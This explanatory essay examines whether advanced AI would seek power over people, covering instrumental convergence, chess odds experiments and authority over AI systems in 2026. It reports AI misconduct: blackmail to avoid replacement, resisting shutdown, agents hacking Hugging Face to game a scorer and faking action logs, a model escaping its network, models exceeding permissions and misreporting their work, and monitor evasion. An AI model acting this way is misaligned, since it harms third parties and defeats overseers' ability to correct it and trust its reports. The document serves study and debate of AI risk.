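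The theorems extend this pattern to much larger environments. If one path offers a copy of everything another path offers and more, the first path is optimal for most reward functions, provided the agent gives enough weight to the distant future. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, so an agent that takes the first path seeks power in that sense.

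"Most" here refers to a count of possible reward functions. Developers do not pick one at random. They could deliberately choose one of the 6 that send the agent left, and the theorem implies only that they have to aim for it. Real training also rarely finds an optimal policy, and a system trained with rewards may end up with aims other than collecting them. Turner later said he had made a serious error by not listening sooner to a critic of his focus on optimal policies, though he still thinks the theorems offer some interesting insight into a system's internal goals. Keeping one's options open also need not take options away from anyone else. A woman who saves half her salary, for example, gains power in Turner's sense without making her neighbours weaker.

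Tarsney proves a more general version that makes fewer assumptions about the agent's goals, and concludes that the idea contains at least some truth. But he shows that it often predicts little, because nobody can rank all of an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. A million pounds and a seat in parliament, for example, help with different goals. The prediction is firmer for an agent that has a good chance of near-absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal. If he is right, how an agent behaves while it is weak may be a poor guide to what it would do with such an opportunity.

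In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) raises a more basic objection, that Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence conflates the usefulness of power to most agents with the claim that most agents will pursue it. Money would be useful to Thorstad, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Most people want some money, but few rob banks to get it and hardly any try to rule the world.

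Defenders answer that AI systems may lack the scruples that stop Thorstad. He accepts that their goals will probably be slightly wrong, but says a system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be harmless. He also thinks crude mistakes are typical of simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. Russell imagined an AI that gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test cancer drugs. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it refused on the grounds that the aim was to reduce suffering. Still, a model that gives the right answer in a conversation may not act on it when it has a task to finish.

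### When would it pay to trade or keep away?

An agent whose aims conflict with ours might have better options than ruling us. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among their young. The wolves could easily eat the young but hunt rodents instead, succeeding in about 67% of attempts near the monkeys and 25% elsewhere. People mostly avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton. The researcher Katja Grace argued in 2023 that we would gladly hire ants to inspect narrow pipes if we could talk to them, and AI systems can talk to us.

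Suppose an agent can try to take control, trade with people or avoid them. If it tries to take control, it succeeds with probability p. It gains W if it succeeds and loses C whether or not it succeeds, so trying is worth pW − C on average. The agent should try only if that is more than it would get from trading or from avoiding people. In the table, C is 5, and p is 10% if people can easily stop the agent and 90% if they cannot. W is 100 for an agent with large ambitions and 42 for one with modest ambitions.

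| Situation | Take control | Trade | Keep away | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to stop, large ambitions | 5 | 40 | 20 | Trade |
| Hard to stop, large ambitions | 85 | 40 | 20 | Take control |
| Hard to stop, modest ambitions | 33 | 40 | 20 | Trade |
| Hard to stop, modest ambitions, people break half their deals | 33 | 20 | 20 | Take control |
| Hard to stop, modest ambitions, plenty of resources elsewhere | 33 | 40 | 45 | Keep away |

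The numbers are invented to illustrate what each outcome depends on. Trade is the agent's best option when people have something it needs and keep their promises, and when control would add little to what it already gets. Keeping away is better when the agent can find what it needs elsewhere and does not expect people to pursue it. Control is better when it takes little effort and is likely to succeed, and the agent wants far more than people would agree to give. Even an agent with modest ambitions can have a reason to seize control if it does not trust people. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein proposed in 2024 that the law should let AI systems own property and make contracts, partly so that they could rely on people's promises.

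Greater capability makes cooperation and avoidance easier as well as conquest, so optimists argue that it need not make conquest more likely. But these effects may not cancel out. A more capable agent can also make for itself what it used to buy, so it may have less reason to cooperate. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from roughly 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960 because tractors and cars did their work more cheaply. Even when trade continues, the weaker party may not be free. Beekeepers feed and protect their bees, but the beekeepers alone decide how much honey to take.

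AI systems might not ignore us, even though most pairs of species ignore each other. Plankton and people need different things, whereas AI systems need electricity, computer chips and land, which people also want. Their position may be closer to that of the miners in gorilla territory.

### Tests in 2025

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers by having each one handle email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. But the model was probably not just playing along with an obvious fiction. In a version where it first considered whether the situation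 was real, it blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, compared with about 7% of the runs in which it concluded that it was being tested.

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in the same year that some OpenAI models interfered with a program that was about to shut them down while they were working through mathematics problems. Two researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the test and found that the models stopped doing this once the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority. The models had apparently interfered because they were trying to finish the problems, not because they had a survival instinct. The coffee robot example still applies, since that robot also resisted only because it had a task to finish.

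### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious case so far involved a real company. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. At first the agents seemed to be trying to steal the test answers, which is how The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* described OpenAI's account.

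METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to understand how the test scored them. Many had been given a task that was impossible because of a mistake in the test, and they had already found a way to produce the right answers without doing the work. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had got those answers, and they hoped to learn how to fool it.

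LeCun does not find this alarming. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that OpenAI had designed their enclosures horribly. Better enclosures might well have prevented the attack. But nobody asked the agents to attack another company, and METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They behaved more like an employee who breaks into another firm to find out how her exam will be marked than like LeCun's model employee. Their behaviour also weakens Thorstad's case, since they could evidently tell right from wrong and went ahead anyway.

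*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, with Nobel Suhendra, 2026) makes a different argument from LeCun's. It argues that neither the blackmail nor the attack is evidence of rogue AI. On this view, language models continue whatever story they are given and cannot ask whether a plan still makes sense, whereas a truly general intelligence would question an absurd command. This may explain why the agents went on, but it doesn't make them safer. An agent that never questions its plan is what Russell described with the coffee robot, and its breaking into a company does much the same harm whether or not it counts as "rogue".

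Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was far more worried. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident feels to her "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She fears that a later group of agents might secretly keep itself running inside an AI company, add newer models and gradually gain control of the company's work. A reader of her essay offered a simpler explanation, that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task.

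That explanation is compatible with Cotra's fear, because the argument from instrumental goals is that agents will seek power while trying to complete a task. The July agents sought information, access to computers and help from one another, which are all commonly listed as instrumental goals. They also tried to falsify records of their own actions, and at least 7% of the records METR examined contained a faked step. But nearly all of this was aimed at the scoring program. Greenblatt (2026), another of the investigators, writes in a summary of the report that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

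Some of the agents' behavior does not fit the argument well. Several agents volunteered for experiments that ended their own runs, to get information for the others. An agent focused on its own survival would not do that, although many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing and so had little to lose. The agents also did not all behave alike. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been in contact for some hours beforehand quickly joined the attack, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, mentions one that judged the attack malicious and took no part.

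METR's evidence has limits. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that often made mistakes. OpenAI set the scope of their work and could remove confidential details from the report. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A single incident could also be a fluke, but The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of others across the major AI companies.

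The agents' activity on Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, partly because many runs had ended and partly because the agents had found little there that helped them fool the scoring program. Agents that wanted power for its own sake would have had good reason to keep their access. But according to OpenAI, the agents continued to break into its own systems after 13 July, outside the period that METR examined.

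## Would a much larger gap in intelligence change the result?

An AI system might one day exceed people in intelligence by far more than people differ from one another. Someone can therefore accept the weak correlations found among students, managers and politicians and still believe that a large enough gap would let the smarter party rule.

### How a narrow range hides a strong effect

Ten-year-olds grow about 6 centimetres a year, but children of exactly the same age differ in height by much more than that. Within a single school year group, where ages differ by at most twelve months, the correlation between age and height is therefore only about 0.26. Among children aged 2 to 18 it is well over 0.9, although they grow at a broadly similar rate.

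The correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership might be low for the same reason. Judge and colleagues corrected their estimate for range restriction, but only to cover the whole human population. Suppose that each extra point of intelligence went on adding the same amount of power outside the human range, and that luck and other qualities mattered as much as they do now. If intelligence varied u times as widely as it does among people, a correlation of r would become

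ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

| Spread of intelligence | Correlation with power | How often the more intelligent of two has more power |
|---|---|---|
| As among people | 0.27 | 59 times in 100 |
| Twice as wide | 0.49 | 66 times in 100 |
| Five times as wide | 0.81 | 80 times in 100 |
| Ten times as wide | 0.94 | 89 times in 100 |

If intelligence varied ten times as much in a mixed population of people and machines as it does among people, the smarter party would usually have more power, even if each extra point of intelligence helped no more than it does today.

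Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect the gap between people and advanced AI to be decisive. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that human brains are far from the limit of what is possible, partly because transistors switch far faster than neurons fire and because developers can copy a trained system. They compare people facing such a system to Aztecs watching Spanish ships arrive, with no idea what a gun could do. *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* is a parable that makes a similar point on a smaller scale. A stranger called Mr. Assi visits a town and beats all its chess players, including those who thought highly of their own game.

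But the Spaniards were not more intelligent than the Aztecs. They had steel, horses and guns, smallpox killed many of their enemies, and tens of thousands of local allies fought beside them. The example shows that an unfamiliar technology can help decide a war. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also requires that a superintelligent system could invent such a technology and get it built before people stopped it.

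### Ten standard deviations above the mean

If the straight line did continue, someone 10 SDs above the mean in intelligence (an IQ of 250) would on average be 0.27 × 10 = 2.7 SDs above the mean in power. About one person in 290 has at least that much power, so in a country of 300 million, about a million people would be more powerful.

That is an average, and some would do much better. About 1 in 60 such agents would reach the one-in-a-million level of power. If the relationship stays linear, the average reaches that level at 17.6 SDs, an IQ of 364, so even a weak effect becomes decisive when the gap is large enough.

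But we have no good reason to trust the line that far. If we extended the growth of a child who is 140 centimetres tall at ten and growing 6 centimetres a year, we would predict a height of 3.2 metres at forty. Children stop growing, and the benefits of intelligence may also level off. They may just as well accelerate, if a system becomes able to do something no human can. The leadership studies included hardly anyone with an IQ above 150, so we can't use them to determine which will happen.

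An IQ of 250 doesn't mean anything. Test makers assign scores by rank so that they fit a bell curve, and a score of 250 would be 10 standard deviations (SDs) above the mean, which only about one person in 10²³ would reach. Roughly 117 billion people have ever lived, and the most intelligent of them would have an IQ of about 201. If we rank the 8 billion people alive today by power in the same way, the most powerful is about 6.3 SDs above the mean, and the scale has no score for an agent that ruled everyone.

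François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, thinks intelligence has a limit and that clever people are already close to it. The economist Noah Smith quotes him on the blog Noahpinion as saying that raising intelligence is less like making a tower taller than "making the ball rounder", which leaves little to improve once the ball is nearly round. Chollet expects machines to have faster processing and better memory, but he thinks people can get most of those benefits from tools. His view is a conjecture, and nobody has measured how close people are to the limit.

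### Are people really so alike?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) disputes the premise that people are nearly identical in intelligence. She uses chess as an example. On its Elo rating scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart, and an amateur is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points above someone who moves at random, according to guesses she found online. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997. She reasons that if people differ this much, a strong effect of intelligence on power should already be visible among them.

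Grace thinks money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty all help people gain power, and she knows of no reason to expect intelligence to outweigh them all in the end. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. The mathematician John von Neumann worked on the atomic bomb, but the project still took 100,000 people several years.

The best reply is that the distance from the worst player to the best doesn't show how much better than the best player it is possible to be. Grace calls this room for improvement "headroom" and expects it to vary. Nobody will ever play noughts and crosses better than a careful child, and forks can hardly be improved. But when two sides compete, a small lead can be enough to win. And von Neumann was only one man, whereas a developer can run many copies of an AI system. Grace accepts that systems with the combined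 ability of a million human civilisations could probably take over, and she ends by calling the risk of extinction from AI "a reasonable concern", though not an overwhelmingly likely outcome.

### Playing without a queen

Chess also offers a rare way to measure how far skill can make up for a lack of resources, because a strong player can give "odds" by starting without some of their pieces. A pawn is usually worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9.

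In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. He puts his own rating at about 1,100 and Stockfish's at 3,549, which gives him about one chance in 1.3 million of winning a normal game. When Stockfish started without its queen, he lost only one game in ten. He avoided obvious blunders and exchanged pieces whenever he could, because his lead mattered more when fewer pieces were left. When Stockfish started without its two bishops, it won half of the few games they played. When it started without a rook, it beat him about 20 times before he drew, and he needed about 30 more games to win one.

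He concluded that even an enormous advantage in skill can fail to make up for a lack of resources. This is true, but his experiment understates what skill can do. Stockfish chooses moves assuming that its opponent will reply well, which is a poor way to play a lost position against someone who makes mistakes. Volunteers have since adapted another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play with pieces missing. The adapted version sets traps, avoids exchanges and keeps the position complicated.

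According to the forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge*, players below the level of FIDE master (a title that normally requires a rating of 2,300) generally can't win a match of fast games against Leela, even when Leela starts without its queen. Time pressure must explain some of the sharp contrast with titotal's result, since his account mentions none.

Leela has also done well against some of the best players in the world. The Spectator's *Man and machine* reports that Leela, playing without one of its knights, beat Hikaru Nakamura, then the world number two, 14–2 in fast games. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps to run the project, adds in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that Nakamura then lost when Leela played without a rook, and drew a match, played with even less time, in which it had no queen. His *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes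 a challenge in which Leela gave up its queen and its opponents gave up only a knight. Titled players, including several grandmasters, played more than 400 games at the slower of the speeds on offer, and only one of them, Jeffery Xiong, finished ahead.

| Missing from Leela's side | Opponent | Time for each player | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura | Fast game | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
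| Queen (opponent missing a knight) | Felix Xie, the runner-up | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Won 32–25 |
| Queen (opponent missing a knight) | Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |
| Rook | 17 players with ratings from 1,900 to 2,463 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |

The last row comes from a club event in November 2025, described in Kaufman's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025). With its handicap, Leela played there as well as an unhandicapped person rated about 2,320. In fast games with the same handicap, against members of the world's top 50, it had performed at about 2,910. So more time to think was worth roughly 600 points to the human players.

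Kaufman estimates that in slow games Leela would score evenly at rook odds against a player rated about 2,400, and at knight odds against one rated about 2,600. If a top program at full strength is rated around 3,550, a missing rook lowers its strength by about 1,150 points and a missing knight by about 950. This comparison is rough, because programs get their ratings mostly from games against one another. The best human players, rated around 2,850, should therefore still win a slow match at either handicap. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster in his sixties, won one at knight odds in January 2025, though it was fairly close, according to another forum thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025).

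Even with an extra rook, people had to play very accurately to beat Leela. In Jerusalem, every winner had an accuracy score (a measure of how closely a player's moves match a strong program's) of at least 97%, and some people lost with 90% to 92%. Drawing was easier. When Leela is far behind, it usually accepts a draw by repetition, and one amateur in Kaufman's thread drew five of his 14 games at rook odds, several of them by closing the position and moving his king back and forth. Someone who only wants to keep things as they are may need much less skill than someone who wants to win.

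An extra piece is also worth less to a player who cannot use it. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, thinks a knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player near master level, but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. In any conflict with an AI system, people would probably start with armies, money and power stations, a far bigger advantage than an extra queen. How much these are worth depends on whether people notice what the system is doing in time to use them.

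The online results may slightly overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of its games, suggests that people may stop playing once they start winning, and may play worse than usual because they copy Leela's fast pace.

### What chess leaves out

Outside chess, as titotal points out, secrets, new technology and betrayal should all favour the more intelligent party. In chess, both players can see the whole board, the rules never change, nobody can invent a new piece and no piece can change sides. A reader of his essay added that a clever system wouldn't let anyone know there was a contest until it had already won, whereas a chess player always knows who the opponent is.

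Other differences favour people. An AI system that depends on them for electricity and computers has a much larger handicap than a chess program playing without its queen. People can also switch off a system that is beating them, if they act early enough. Leela's handicap versions had played over a million games by December 2025 and could lose any of them without consequences, but a system that tried to seize power and failed might not get a second attempt. It could practise on simulated people, just as Leela's developers trained it against programs that imitate human players, but the practice might not help if real governments behaved differently from the simulation.

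Superhuman play does not require perfect understanding. The Spectator describes a game in which Stockfish rated its position as winning although its opponent had built a fortress that people can easily recognise. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* uses similar blind spots to argue that an AI system wouldn't have to be better than people at everything to defeat them. That is true, but a strong chess program chooses what kind of position to aim for, while in a wider conflict people might be able to choose to compete where the AI system is weak.

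### Planning in an unpredictable world

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that intelligence has diminishing returns where plans take years and depend on many other people. They compare two imagined firms, one with AI in every post and one with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers. They expect no great difference between the firms, because much of an AI's advantage would come from work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a program or the design of a bridge. A strategy with hundreds of branches is much less useful when nobody can predict what competitors, customers and governments will do.

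The mathematics of chaotic systems supports part of this. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error has grown 32-fold, which takes ten days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times as accurately allows about ten more doublings, which adds 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20, so a million times the accuracy extends the forecast from ten days to about fifty.

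An agent can do well in the distant future without predicting it. A sailor who can't predict next week's wind can still adjust the sails every minute, and a better sailor usually arrives first. A chief executive with no long-term strategy might beat a rival by reacting sensibly to every piece of news within seconds.

Barak and Edelman also cite intelligence tests of Swedish conscripts, in which those who became chief executives and politicians scored lower on average than those who became doctors. But this is better evidence of how organisations choose their leaders than of what a far more intelligent leader could do. Their strongest argument is that people will have AI tools of their own, so AI won't be competing against unaided humans. Chess suggests that this protection may not last. In 2005 two amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also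 had computers. Programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. The tools also have to be trustworthy, because an adviser who decides which options a minister sees may have more power than the minister.

They are also sceptical about manipulation, and mention how hard it is to talk a dog into giving up a bone. But a dog can't follow an argument, and most owners know they can get it to drop the bone by offering a piece of sausage.

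### Five things that slow intelligence down

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asks what else intelligence needs in order to achieve anything. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* lists five limits:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells divide and animals grow no faster because a scientist is brilliant.
- Some questions need data that nobody has yet collected.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead.
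- People impose constraints, such as laws, clinical trials and a reluctance to change their habits.
- Physical laws set limits that no one can break.

Amodei himself replies that intelligent systems find ways around most of these limits over time, for example by designing faster experiments. He thinks powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. That would be very fast, though slower than an overnight explosion.

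The limits on his list would also constrain a hostile system less than they constrain growth. A company that develops a drug has to wait for the regulator, but a system trying to seize power might ignore the law. Physics and missing data would still limit it.

### Capability without power

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating capability as power. They argue that people became powerful mainly through technology, and that AI is another technology that can add to human power. For them, the important factor is how much power people let AI systems have. They also doubt that there is much room to outperform humans outside a few fields such as chess. Smith quotes their prediction that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting events such as elections, because chance limits accuracy and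 good forecasters are already near that limit.

A small advantage can still be decisive if it applies often enough. Someone with a 51% chance of winning each even-money bet has about a 98% chance of being ahead after 10,000 bets of the same size. A system that was only slightly better than people at predicting prices could grow rich this way. The same reasoning doesn't apply to one big gamble, such as a coup, where a 51% chance of success leaves a 49% chance of failure. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people can withhold power from a capable system, but people have to want to, and the more useful the system is, the more they give up by withholding it.

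Smith suggests that AI could change the world even if individual intelligence has nearly reached its limit. An economy can add more AI by building data centres, but it has no similar way to add geniuses. AI might also find patterns that are too complicated for anyone to understand but reliable enough to use, as it seems to have done with language. If economies or elections also follow such patterns, some of what looks like chance to human forecasters isn't chance.

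### From theorems to shopkeeping

AI already has a clear advantage over people in mathematics. Smith wrote in 2026 that an AI model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for 87 years. Yet he found daily life and employment little changed, and he has suggested that AI may never be much better than thoughtful people at choosing a film or a place for lunch.

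Forecasting is a better test, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuous comparison called ForecastBench, which scores forecasts by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the best human forecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101. The institute projected from the trend that models would match the best humans around November 2026. Parity would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who deny only that AI will clearly surpass humans. Chess programs took several decades to match the best humans and then kept improving, so results from the years after parity will be more informative than parity itself.

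Running a business tests both planning and dealing with people. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has models run a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with a record of about $8,000, partly by promising refunds that it did not pay. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000. Models have improved quickly since, so this gap may have narrowed or closed.

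Real customers have been harder to handle than simulated ones. When an earlier Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's office in spring 2025, it lost money, partly because staff talked it into discounts and it sold metal cubes below cost. A later version with better tools mostly made a profit. But in December 2025, journalists at The Wall Street Journal persuaded a similar system in their newsroom to give away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation. When a second AI agent was put in charge to restore discipline, the journalists forged a board document suspending that agent's authority, and prices went back to zero.

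## Who holds authority over AI systems now, and how could that change?

In late 2026, people still own AI systems, set their tasks and withdraw them, though the systems have done mathematics better than almost anyone as well as run shops badly. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the communities behind Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, say they have verified the proof. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company's Astra model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. Despite these abilities, neither system had any say in whether its makers would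 release it.

### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to have no internet access found a weakness in the network and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI ended the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then imposed a much broader pause, halting training and testing of its most capable models and any work in which they used tools. It set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of their enclosures, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

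During this pause OpenAI also shelved a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model sometimes exceeded its permissions in tests and described its actions inaccurately. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that it had also become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this improvement against the unauthorised behaviour.

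GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably keep to the limits people set, but OpenAI could still shelve it. OpenAI therefore had control over the model but incomplete authority. Even when a model follows instructions, it is unclear whether it accepts anyone's right to give them or has only learned a habit that training rewarded.

A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports and, in some tests, better at evading checks on its written reasoning. People decided to release it despite these results.

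Anthropic has postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to make later ones more capable. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models and that Amodei called the training delay a precaution.

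Owners also withdraw models for ordinary commercial reasons. Despite users' complaints, OpenAI will remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December to free computing power for newer models, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026).

### What successful shutdowns leave out

These decisions are good evidence that higher test scores have not given AI systems authority, but much weaker evidence about systems more capable than today's. OpenAI could end the September run because it noticed the problem and the model had no effective way to keep running.

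People can count only the incidents they detect. Suppose models try to escape 20 times, monitors catch 18 of the attempts, and people stop all 18. The human record would look perfect, as it would if monitors had caught only five attempts and people had stopped those. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

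Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic doubt that the strongest unreleased models can ever be released safely. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources. She reported debates about whether to keep such models inside the companies or stop training new ones. One researcher told her that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Worried employees may be more willing than contented ones to talk to a journalist, but senior staff have said similar things publicly. According to Exame, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called in November for a limit on the most powerful systems until people can reliably control them.

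Outsiders also have to take the companies' word for much of this. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends. The post still accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic had mentioned the delay in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

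### Leading a quarter of the research

AI systems could also gain authority because people hand it to them. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The figure counts work in which Claude takes the lead under human supervision, a level Anthropic labels AL4. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and an AI company has an interest in how fast its product seems to improve. Leading work also differs from choosing it. An assistant who runs a quarter of a laboratory's experiments doesn't necessarily decide what the laboratory studies or whether she keeps her job.

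OpenAI's models are taking on more of this work too. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement, which it has defined as roughly the effect of giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* found that weekly requests to its strongest models per active business user rose 3.5-fold between April and November 2026, while requests to all its models rose 1.4-fold. But a request may concern anything from a spreadsheet formula to a merger, so the figures don't show how many decisions people have delegated.

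In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished "formal authority", the right to decide, from "real authority", effective control over decisions. A boss who knows much less than a subordinate can keep formal authority but lose real authority, because the boss will usually approve whatever the subordinate proposes as long as their interests are similar enough.

Suppose a bank manager and an AI system both judge whether a customer will repay a loan. The system is right 95% of the time and the manager 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the system is right in 19% of cases (0.95 × 0.2), and only the manager is right in 4% (0.05 × 0.8). When they disagree, the system is right about 83% of the time (19 cases out of 23). If its accuracy rises to 99%, it is right in about 96% of disagreements. A manager who wants good results should stop overruling it, and her formal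 authority then has no effect on the decisions.

Relying on the system is sensible while its aims match the manager's. But a good record on ordinary loans is weak evidence of how the system will act in a rare case where their aims differ. By then the manager may be out of practice, and the bank may have dismissed the staff who could have noticed the problem.

### Institutions that no longer need people

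Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that whole societies could lose influence in a similar way. Economies and governments serve people partly because people choose what to buy and whom to vote for, and partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems do most of the work more cheaply, institutions have less reason to keep people content. The losses in one area then add to those in another. Companies that employ almost nobody can still lobby for laws that suit them, and a government that depends on those companies for revenue has reason to listen.

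Oil states are a partial precedent. Several Gulf monarchies pay for most of their spending with oil and gas and need little tax from their citizens. Many of those citizens live well, but they have little say in government. Norway also has a great deal of oil, but it was a democracy long before it discovered it in 1969 and remains one, which suggests that institutions can survive such a change if they are already strong.

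Pensioners are a counterexample to the simplest version of the argument. Most no longer work, yet politicians in many democracies fear them more than any other group of voters, because the law counts their votes equally. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that the law depends on officials, police and soldiers, who might refuse to serve a government that cancelled an election. A government with AI systems in those jobs would need far fewer people's agreement to cancel one.

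People could respond by taxing AI companies heavily or by giving every citizen a share in them. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make this difficult, because a country or company that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't.

### Firms that run themselves

Patel expects competition to matter more than any single brilliant machine. He predicts that automated firms will outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways". One advantage, which he had described in a 2025 essay, is that such a firm could copy its best engineers and managers as easily as it copies software.

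Such a change might be hard to notice because it would have no obvious moment of takeover. Suppose automated firms have 1% of a market and grow 30% a year, while the others grow 3%. The automated firms would reach half of the market after about 20 years and 90% after about 29. These growth rates are invented, and regulators or customers could slow the process.

An automated firm could win a market without ruling people. It would still have human owners, who could replace the system that runs it. In Delaware, where most large American companies register, every director must be human. But directors who could no longer follow the business would be in the same position as the bank manager. If they insisted on making the decisions themselves, they might lose customers to a firm whose directors let the system decide.

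Competition already limits what AI companies can do with their authority over their own models. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's view that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose almost half its lead in a six-week delay. In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models within ten days of each other, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

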